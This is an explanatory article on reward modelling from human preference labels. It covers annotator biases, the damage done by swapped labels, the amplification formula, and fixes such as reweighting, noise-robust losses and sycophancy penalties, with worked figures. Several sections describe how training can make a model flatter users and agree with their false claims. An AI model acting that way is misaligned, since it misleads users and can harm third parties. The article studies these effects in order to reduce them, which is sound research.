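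Users may enjoy a response that isn't acceptable. Most might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, which is good evidence about enjoyment but not about whether the model should write them. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice that a phrase demeans some group, a majority vote will approve it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could select annotators from the people most directly affected by such harm.

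According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what the user wants. It helps people make informed decisions without pretending that hard choices have one best answer, and it respects users' values, which can take priority over their immediate requests. It also considers other people. These standards explain why an assistant shouldn't endorse a false belief even if everyone in the conversation would enjoy it. The weakness is that someone has to write the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to agree on them collectively and don't offer a definitive list, so for now developers have to make most of the decisions.

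### Four tests

No single position handles every influence well. People's actual choices are a good guide to taste but a poor one to facts, and standards for an assistant work better for facts than for taste. The four tests below combine the positions, but they are not an established procedure.

1. **Does the choice survive changes that are irrelevant to the responses?** The auditor can show the pair again in the other order, or on another day.
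2. **Would the annotator withdraw the choice on learning a relevant fact?** The auditor can tell a random half of annotators that, for example, a cited page doesn't support the claim, and then ask everyone to choose again. Some people will switch anyway, so the uninformed half provides the baseline. If 50% switch with the fact and 32% without it, the fact accounts for about 18 points.
3. **Do intended users share the preference?** The auditor can show the same pairs to people who would use the product for that task.
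4. **Do people value the feature itself, or as a sign of something else?** The auditor can separate the feature from what it usually indicates, for example by adding words that contain no information.

The last test matters because training leads the policy to produce answers unlike those annotators saw. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that unless we know why people prefer an option, we're unlikely to predict which new options they would endorse.

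Each test relies on normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant, which facts matter and who the intended users are. Writing these decisions down lets other people dispute them. The verdicts in the table are judgments, and some would be different for another product.

| Influence | Survives irrelevant changes? | Withdrawn on learning a relevant fact? | Shared by intended users? | Valued itself or as a sign? | Verdict |
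|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | No, where it decides the choice | No fact about the responses is involved | No, if users see only one answer | Neither | Ignore |
| Fatigue | No | Possibly, after rereading | No | Neither | Ignore |
| Length | Mostly | Yes, if the extra text is padding | Depends on the user and task | Mostly a sign of useful content | Reward the content, not the words |
| Formatting | Mostly | Sometimes, if it hides thin content | Depends on the task and screen | Both | Keep where it helps people read |
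| Confidence | Mostly | Often, if the answer is wrong | Yes, when the answer deserves it | Mostly a sign of correctness | Reward confidence that matches the evidence |
| Agreement | Mostly | Sometimes, if the user is wrong | Often, even when the user is wrong | Both | Keep when the user is right |
| Expertise | Mostly | Less often, since experts know more of the facts | Yes for correctness, less so for professional conventions | Both | Keep error detection; keep conventions for professional users |
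| Taste | Only if the preference is firm | Rarely | Differs between users | Itself | Keep the variety |

### Length

Whether length passes the tests depends on what the extra words contain. Annotators who chose the longer wine-stain answer would probably stand by it on a second look, but many wouldn't if half of it repeated the other half. The reward model should therefore reward the steps, facts and warnings that readers need, without rewarding or penalising length itself. A penalty on length would punish useful explanation as well as padding.

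As HelpSteer3 argues, readers can skip what they don't need. But annotators are paid to read both answers, and users in the middle of a task are not, so users may want shorter answers than annotators choose, even if the two groups have the same tastes. An auditor would have to test this with users while they are doing the task, not while they are calmly comparing answers.

Even when annotators prefer longer answers because they want detail, that preference holds only up to some length. The HelpSteer3 labels contained no evidence that anyone wanted answers as long as those the trained policy later wrote. A developer who decides to reproduce a preference for longer answers should do so only within the range of lengths that annotators compared.

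### Warmth

The reward model has more reason to reproduce a preference for warmth than one for length, because many people want warmth for its own sake. A kind answer and a brisk one could give the same advice to the user who was panicking about a presentation, and preferring the kind one wouldn't be a mistake. Removing the warmth to make users more self-reliant would be like limiting the child's chocolate. But a user with a database error may not want any sympathy, so the reward model should learn when people want warmth.

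The preference for warm answers could still fail a test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain makes annotators choose comforting answers. If they are right, rested annotators would choose warm answers less often. Readers might also take kindness as a sign of competence and so miss errors in a kind answer, much as they can in a confident one.

It is less clear what to do if people enjoy warmth now and regret it later. Neither reaction is obviously the true preference, as the economists' dispute shows. But a user who has acted on the advice knows how it turned out, so asking users again at that point would be a better test than asking them to imagine being more rational. If they still prefer the warm answer, a developer would need a strong reason to remove the warmth.

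### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

The reward model should clearly favour agreement with true claims. When a claim is false, many annotators would probably prefer the correction once they learned the truth. But a user who is convinced that vaccines cause autism might read the evidence, reject it and still prefer the answer that agrees. Some of the intended users would share that preference even after seeing the evidence, so the standard has to come from outside their choices, as it does with energy tariffs. Because truthfulness is part of an assistant's role, the reward model should favour the correction. People's preferences can still determine how gently the assistant words it.

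The decision is harder for contested claims. Suppose a user writes that they were right to miss their sister's wedding after a quarrel. Perhaps no fact would make them stop preferring an answer that takes their side, and most users in that position might feel the same. But the sister isn't part of the conversation, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people whose chatbot endorsed their actions became less willing to make amends. None of the four tests takes the sister's interests into account, but the good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe would consider them.

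A reward model could favour an answer that acknowledges the hurt, describes how the sister might see things and leaves the decision to the user, even when annotators preferred a different one. Overriding their labels is defensible here because the answer affects the sister, who had no say in them. But a developer who overrode the labels for every moral or political opinion would soon be using the same justification to impose their own views.

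### When the tests conflict

A reasonable order is to discard influences that depend only on irrelevant circumstances, then put accuracy and avoiding harm to others ahead of popularity. Among the remaining answers, the reward model should follow the intended users' tastes and avoid favoring a single answer where those tastes differ. This order gives considerable power to whoever judges the facts and harms, so it is safest where people can check the answer and riskiest in politics and morality.

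A reward model should treat expert judgments of fact and taste differently. Creative writing experts disliked some AI passages that general readers preferred. The experts' greater knowledge of writing doesn't make the readers' enjoyment a mistake, so a general assistant should follow the readers. But if a medical expert finds a dangerous error in an answer that patients like, the reward model should follow the expert, because the patients presumably want safe advice too.

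Requiring intended users to share a preference can also suppress reasonable minority views. If the preference needed majority support, the 1963 answer about Malaysia could fail simply because more people think of 1957. It would be better to check whether a substantial group of users holds the preference, and then whether it rests on an error. This makes the test easier to pass, so the other tests have to screen out more of the preferences that the reward model shouldn't reproduce.

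Users sometimes ask for something they would not want if they knew more. Suppose someone asks for a one-line answer about taking two medicines together, and the shortest answer leaves out a dangerous interaction. The user does prefer brevity, and other users may too, but almost anyone would accept a longer answer if they knew what the short one left out. The reward model should favour the shortest answer that includes the warning.

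## Keeping unwanted influences out of the reward model

To keep an unwanted influence out of a reward model's scores, a developer can collect the labels differently, change how the model learns from them, or adjust the scores afterwards. The later corrections generally need stronger assumptions, so it makes sense to start with the earlier ones.

### What flawed labels do to a reward model

Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of its 160,800 training pairs. The main measure was the reward margin, the average score of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones, on 8,552 test pairs with their original labels. According to a fitted curve, swapping about 16% of labels halved DeBERTa's margin, and swapping about 33% halved Gemma's. DeBERTa's accuracy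 at predicting the test labels changed much less.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (points) | Test pairs where the model reversed the clean model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The reversed choices are more worrying than the halved margin. By the earlier arithmetic for random noise, flipping about 23% of labels halves a true gap of 1 without changing which response scores higher. If every gap shrank by half, a developer could restore the effect on the policy by doubling β, the strength of the optimisation. No change to β can undo the reversed choices, though some reversals would probably appear even between two models trained on clean labels.

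Label flips do far more damage when they are concentrated on close pairs. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa reversed 40% of the clean model's choices, and the margin nearly vanished in both models. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins reversed only 23%. This is a little surprising, since a wrong label on a clear pair is the bigger error, and the result needs to be repeated on other datasets. If it holds, it matters a lot, because annotators are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs.

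The corrupted models also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels randomly swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contain no information about quality, yet the scores still weren't random. Their ordinary correlation with length fell back to 0.15, but their rank correlation was 0.39.

To test how corrupted labels would affect the answers users get, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest. The clean model, trained on the same dataset with its original labels, then scored the selected responses. Selecting with the clean model raised the score by 0.335, while selecting with the model trained on 50% swapped labels raised it by almost nothing. Because the clean model was the gold standard, the experiment measures how far corruption moves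 a model from it and can't detect any bias the original annotators shared.

### When training makes a trait more common

Random flips weaken the reward, but a shared bias points it in the wrong direction. Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when training amplifies such a bias. In the ideal solution described earlier, training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(β × reward) and then divides by Z, the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's responses. Let g be 1 if a response has some trait, such as agreeing with a false claim, and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's share after training is the average of g × e^(β × reward), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting share, which is the average of g, gives

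change in share = covariance(g, e^(β × reward)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's responses to one prompt. The trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it covaries with the exponentiated reward.

Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers agree with a user's false claim, and each scores 0.5 higher than every correction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means annotators prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Training multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by e^(0.5β).

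| β | Weight on agreeing answers | Share that agree after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 40% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 65% |

Training has amplified a mild preference into the policy's usual behaviour. This was possible only because the starting model sometimes agreed with the claim.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to the labels using mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the false claim and the other corrects it. To calculate their bias statistic, they convert the share of people who prefer the agreeing response in each pair to log-odds. The average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs equals the difference between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting responses, provided the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward model fits it perfectly.

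This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most mixed pairs. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat any correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% are such crude flattery that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, yet their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. Very weak training, with β below about 0.1, would make agreement slightly rarer. At β = 2, the crude flattery almost disappears, the other agreeing answers become more common, and agreement rises from 20% to 34%. An auditor should therefore compare the exponentiated rewards at the β the developer plans to use, not just the averages.

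To test the theory, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's earlier one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with open reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses averaged a higher reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the theory predicts, picking the top-scoring response from a larger sample made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

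The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the drift. The researchers produced the two groups by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, which may also have changed tone and length. They acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding partly to style.

### Balanced order and repeated items

Randomising the order of responses breaks the link between position and quality, as long as the software assigns positions independently of the responses' other features. Similarly, having someone other than the prompt's writer label the responses could reduce agreement bias by breaking the link between a mistaken belief in the prompt and the annotator's own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person does both, since that person may share the mistaken belief, but they haven't tested whether changing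 the annotator helps.

Repeated items are most valuable on close pairs because flips do so much damage there. If each annotator has a 62% chance of choosing the better response, a majority of five is right 72% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. Dropping inconsistent annotators is riskier, as the PluriHarms example showed.

### Covariates

A developer can also train the reward model with an extra term for an unwanted influence, like the position and style terms in the earlier regressions, and leave that term out of the final score. This works well for influences that aren't in the reward model's input, such as position or the time in the session. The earlier estimate suggests that correcting for position would roughly double the gap between Copilot Arena's best and worst models.

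Length is harder to keep out, because the reward model's score can depend on how long a response is. The model can fit the labels just as well by including the length effect in its own score and leaving the extra term at zero. Style control on Chatbot Arena doesn't have this problem because it gives each language model one fixed strength, whatever the length of a particular answer. A reward model needs an extra constraint, such as requiring the score to be uncorrelated with length. If longer answers really are better on average, that constraint also removes some of the real difference in quality from the score.

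*CoLD* (2025) takes a related approach for reward models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. It treats a step's score as the result of both its correctness and its length, estimates the score that length alone would produce, and subtracts that from the actual score. This assumes that the two effects can be separated, which is more plausible in mathematics, where a step is right or wrong, than in advice, where an extra sentence may be the useful part.

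### Paired examples that break the link

If longer responses usually win in the preference labels, a developer can add pairs in which they don't. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to show the feature strongly, and they kept the original choice as the label. They then fine-tuned existing reward models on these new pairs and ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

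The reward models' average disagreement with people's majority choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the drop came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1), while disagreement over length fell only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose for list formatting, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did, so there was no excess to correct, and training on the new pairs made them penalize both.

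The method assumes that the feature deserves less reward than the reward model currently gives it. The feature loses in every added pair, so the number of pairs matters. In the earlier example, the longer response won 600 of 1,000 pairs. Adding 200 pairs in which it loses lowers its win rate to 50%, but adding 1,000 lowers it to 30%, and the reward model may learn to score short answers higher. The rewrite can also change more than one feature. If it adds an error along with the jargon, the reward model may learn to penalize the error instead of the jargon.

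*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tries to teach a reward model which differences to ignore as well as which to penalise. In some of its training pairs, the answers differ mainly in one real quality, and the better one is labelled as preferred. For other pairs, it takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers the new question. Training on a tie pushes the two scores together, so a reward model that favours bullet points in irrelevant answers will learn to stop. This doesn't settle how much bullet points should count when both answers are relevant.

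### Reweighting

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data by the validity of the user's claim, the type of claim and the user's openness to disagreement, then reweighting the groups before training. They didn't test this. Reweighting changes how much each group counts but not its labels, so it helps only if the labels in the group given more weight are sound.

The two made-up datasets from the section on agreement show the danger. Both had an overall margin of 9 points for agreement, but only dataset B's annotators favoured agreement when the user's claim was false. Counting those comparisons three times lowers the margin to 2 points in A but raises it to 15 in B. Dataset B needs new labels from annotators who can recognise the false claims, perhaps with the aids described earlier.

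A developer can also reweight individual pairs. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, made small rule-based edits to the chosen response, changing its formatting, wordiness or tone but not its main content. If the edits change the reward margin a lot, the reward model is probably relying on style for that pair, so the pair gets less weight:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

The sensitivity is the average change in the margin, plus an extra amount for edits that make the model prefer the rejected response. If removing bold type cuts a margin from 1.0 to 0.4, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the weight is 0.4.

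They trained two reward models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on RM-Bench. On the hard part of the benchmark, where style favours the wrong response, the smaller model improved from 41.3% to 50.0% and the larger from 49.8% to 54.4%. Guessing would score 50%, so the corrected models still struggle when a wrong answer looks better than a right one.

Recalculating the weights throughout training gave the best result. Fixing them before training lowered the smaller model's score to 38.5%, because an untrained reward model hasn't yet learned the shortcuts it will later use.

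The method assumes that the edits leave quality unchanged. If an edit removes a useful heading, the reward model should lower the score, but the method still reduces the pair's weight. The published formula also gives the minimum weight to both a pair that falls from 5 to 4 and one that falls from 1 to 0, although the first preference was never in doubt.

### Noise-robust losses

Other methods assume that some labels are wrong and change the loss to compensate. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does this for direct preference optimization (DPO). Suppose each label has the same chance ε of flipping. Let a be the ordinary loss for the recorded label and b the loss for the opposite label. The corrected loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states it, is

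corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × a − ε × b) / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is 0.1 and the model scores the truly preferred response one point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for the correct label and 1.31 for the flipped one. The corrected losses are 0.19 and 1.44. Since the label is correct nine times in ten, the corrected loss averages 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1.44 = 0.31, the same as the loss with clean labels. The correction works for any ε below one half. At one half, the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero.

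The developer has to know ε, and estimates vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that 5–20% covers most real data. For HH-RLHF, Wu infers 10–15% from the agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic error detector that flagged 39%. That can't be a rate of random flips, because it would limit any model's accuracy on held-out labels to 61%, and Wu's small reward model reached about 67%. The detector examined 321,600 samples, twice the number of pairs, so it apparently judged each response alone. A good response that lost to a better one would then look like an error.

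Real errors also depend on the content. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) simulated this by flipping labels according to features such as response length. It compared ordinary DPO, the fixed-rate correction above (rDPO) and a new method, FA-DPO, which estimates a separate chance of flipping for each pair. The table shows how often a small model trained on the flipped labels predicted the unflipped test labels.

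| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

At 40%, the fixed-rate correction did worse than no correction. FA-DPO did far better, but the test favored it, since the flips came from the same kind of feature-based formula it uses to find them. With no added flips, FA-DPO raised accuracy by nearly 5 points, but its answers won about as often as those from ordinary DPO. The labels came from AI feedback, so the experiment provides little evidence about human mistakes.

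FA-DPO can reverse a label when it estimates a greater than 50% chance that the label was flipped. If annotators really want longer answers to some questions, it could treat their preference as an error and train the policy to give shorter ones.

Pan and colleagues leave out suspicious labels instead of correcting them. Their method compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar examples and ignores the fraction that fits worst. With simulated noise, it cut the average squared error on HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, from 0.083 to 0.063. Policies trained with the resulting reward models also did better on safety tests, though an AI judge scored these tests. The researchers concede that the method may fail when noise resembles a systematic pattern. For example, if nine annotators miss an invented citation in similar answers and one expert catches it, the expert's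 label looks wrong.

A loss that assumes labels flip at random cannot remove a bias that annotators share, and may enlarge it. In the first section's example, a taste for confidence left the better response with 45% of labels, a gap of −0.2. If a developer assumes that 10% of these labels flipped at random, the corrected share is (0.45 − 0.10) / 0.80, or about 44%, and the gap grows to −0.25. When labels differ because people's tastes differ, a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores is better than one that treats the minority's labels as noise.

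### Reward penalties

The last option is to leave the reward model alone and subtract something from its scores while training the policy. For agreement, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops it from increasing:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

The penalty applies only when the user's claim is false. Its size is λ = log(A/C)/β, where A and C are the averages of e^(β × reward) over the agreeing and correcting responses, or zero if that value is negative. In the example where agreeing answers all scored 0.5 higher, λ is 0.5. Agreement then stays at its initial 20% for any β, but the penalty doesn't reduce it. Among all policies that don't increase agreement, the policy trained with this penalty is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced.

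Shapira and colleagues didn't train a policy with the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman that subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward. This reduced sycophancy when the reward model was used to pick the best of several responses.

The penalty depends on a detector that recognises both false claims and agreement with them. Suppose the detector mistakes a user's true claim for a false one. The starting model agrees with the claim 80% of the time, answers that agree score 0.5 higher, and β is 2. A λ of 0.5 stops training from increasing the agreement. But a developer who uses a single penalty for all prompts might set λ at 1, and the policy would then agree with the user, who is right, only 60% of the time. The policy can also learn to endorse a claim in ways the detector misses, such as mentioning only the evidence in its favour.

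Length penalties have similar problems. They are meant for reward models that overvalue length, but some newer reward models already score short answers to mathematics problems higher than long ones, and a penalty would widen that gap.

AI judges need correction too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose written criteria either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppressing them. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

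### Checks before and after training

An auditor can test a correction by planting a bias in the training data before training the reward model, then checking whether the correction removes it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) did this by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of some training responses, for example 40% of them. A correction that can't remove a bias toward such an obvious phrase is unlikely to remove a bias toward subtler flattery, though passing the test doesn't guarantee that it will.

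The usual check on a trained reward model is its accuracy on held-out labels. This can miss a bias shared by the training and test labels, because the same annotators, or people like them, produced both. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs. In 100 of them the wrong answer sounds more confident, and annotators choose it in 70. One reward model always picks the correct answer in these 100 pairs, and another always picks the confident one. If both predict 675 of the other 900 labels, the first model's accuracy is 70.5% and the second's is 74.5%.

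| Reward model | Labels predicted in the 100 pairs | Overall label accuracy | Correct answers picked in the 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the correct answer | 30 | 70.5% | 100 |
| Picks the confident answer | 70 | 74.5% | 0 |

Held-out accuracy is 4 points higher for the worse model. The auditor needs a separate test set whose answers specialists have checked, and should report results separately for each kind of pair. An overall score can hide a change even when its labels are sound. The average score on RewardBench hardly moved after Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models on their new pairs, although the models' preferences for jargon and vagueness changed a lot.

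Random label noise needs a different check. Wu compared pairs of reward models on the same test items, counting the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. This detected 10% label corruption in 64% of comparisons and 20% corruption in all of them, though overall accuracy had fallen by only 0.9 and 2.5 points respectively. The test requires a reward model known to have been trained on clean labels, which most developers don't have. They could train one on a smaller set of carefully checked labels, but would then have to account for the difference in training set size.

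For style, the auditor can reuse the rewriting test that Bharadwaj and colleagues applied to length and lists. The reward model should choose the exaggerated version as often as people do, which isn't necessarily 50% of the time. For sycophancy, people chose the exaggerated version about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Running the test before and after a correction shows whether the correction has gone too far.

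Before any policy training, an auditor can then use the amplification formula to forecast how common each trait would become. The auditor samples many responses to each prompt from the starting model and weights each by e^(β × reward). If lists appear in 30% of the samples but account for 55% of the weight, training will probably produce many more lists. When β is large, a few responses carry most of the weight, so the forecast needs large samples. The forecast will also miss answers the starting model almost never writes, such as the very long ones that training on HelpSteer3 produced.

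A higher reward after policy training is not evidence of better answers. In Wu's experiment, even a reward model trained with half its labels swapped gave higher scores as it chose from more responses. The auditor should instead count the traits in the policy's answers before and after training, and have people with enough time and access to sources compare the two sets without knowing which is which. If the later answers are longer, more confident or more agreeable but no more accurate or useful, the developer should re-examine the labels before training further.
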